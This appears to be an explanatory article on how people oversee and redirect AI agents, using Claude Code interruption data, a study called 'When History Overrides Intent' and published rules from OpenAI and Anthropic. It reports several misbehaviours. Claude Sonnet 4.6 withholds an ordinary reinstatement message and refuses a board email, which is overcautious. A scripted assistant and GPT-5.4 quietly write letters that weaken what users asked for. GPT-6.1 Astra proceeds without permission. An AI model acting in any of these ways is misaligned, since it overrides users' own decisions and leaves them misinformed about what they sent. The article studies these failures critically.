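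Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users still supervise the agent, but in a different way. That is plausible, since someone who approves every action can refuse one and so has less need to interrupt. But the figures don't show whether experienced users interrupt at the right moments, and people who were unhappy with the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

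A person has to be there to interrupt an agent. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 per cent ran for more than 45 minutes, by which time the person may have left. It therefore helps if the agent stops by itself when it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches. People most often interrupted to correct it or supply technical information it lacked, and only 5 per cent of their interruptions were to change what they had asked for. Claude itself classified these reasons. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong times.

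Undoing a mistake is often easier than preventing it, because the person can see what went wrong. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

People sometimes have to pay to be able to undo a decision. The woman's $380 flight costs $90 more with the right to cancel. If she would otherwise lose the whole fare, the extra $90 is worth paying when the chance she will need to cancel is above about 24 per cent. If her only worry is that the agent gets one booking in 20 wrong, she would do better to check the dates before it pays.

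### Changing direction

A person may also want to stop because she has changed her mind. *When History Overrides Intent* describes an experiment in which 360 people managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. Each worked with an AI assistant on a letter to attract other investors. After another investor pulled out, all 360 decided to withdraw and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling the investment.

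The assistant's replies were scripted. For one group of 60, it wrote a letter cancelling the investment, as asked, and 53 people sent it. For another group of 60, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment and didn't point out the change. People could ask for a correction, but 45 sent the suspension letter and seven sent a cancellation. The second group was no more likely than the first to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision.

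Not all 45 necessarily acted against their wishes. Afterwards, 34 said they wanted to suspend the investment, while 11 said they still wanted to cancel. Even in the group that got the right letter, 26 of 60 ended up preferring suspension, so many people's decision to cancel can't have been very firm. The 11 are the clearest evidence that a person can give an instruction, see the result, approve it, and still do something other than what they intended.

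When the assistant openly argued against the decision before writing anything, only 47 to 60 per cent of people sent a letter, but every letter sent was a real cancellation. Offering advice that people could decline had a similar result, with 61 per cent sending a letter. Asking people whether they are sure can therefore stop them from carrying out their decision, which is a reason to save the question for important decisions.

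### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies publish rules on whose goals their models should pursue. OpenAI (2025) says in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec that a model should obey users and developers unless their instructions fall into specific categories, such as those that could cause harm. When instructions conflict, a "chain of command" determines which one applies. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also describes a "No other objectives" rule, which commits the company to optimizing answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

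Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, gives its models a larger role. It says Claude should have good values of its own and may refuse to take part in things it considers wrong, though it should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it. For ordinary tasks, however, the user's goals come first. Claude should look for the aims behind a request and the user's unstated standards, and respect her right to make decisions about her own life. If she wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is poor, Claude may say so but should then fix it her way.

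The two companies' rules on asking questions are similar. OpenAI expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the world. Anthropic's constitution says Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, avoid holding up long tasks unnecessarily, and consider pausing just before a destructive action. Neither company says exactly how much doubt justifies a question, and the answer depends on how much a mistake would harm the user.

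Rules like these describe what a company wants, but its models may behave differently. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it went ahead with tasks without permission. In HumanAgencyBench, models from several companies did poorly at asking clarifying questions.

*When History Overrides Intent* also tested six models on requests that reversed an earlier direction. Each model spent ten rounds helping an executive think about a senior employee he had removed. He then asked for a message that went against that conversation, such as an offer to reinstate the employee. GPT-5.5 wrote the message in all 45 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in four, and in most of the others it withheld the message and asked him to explain or reconsider. When five of the models got the same requests without the earlier conversation, they wrote every message, so the history made the difference. Anthropic's rules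 would allow a model to voice a concern, but withholding an ordinary work email is hard to reconcile with their example of fixing the bug the user's way.

OpenAI's models did no better in a second test, in which a founder discussed plans to list his company on the stock market, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board about his decision. Claude refused to write the email in all 15 runs. GPT-5.4 refused in two and, in the other 13, wrote that the plan was on hold or would resume later. Both tests used scripted conversations, so they can't show how often this happens in normal use. But if a founder skims GPT-5.4's email and sends it, he will think he has told the board about his decision, whereas after a refusal he at least knows he still has to tell them.
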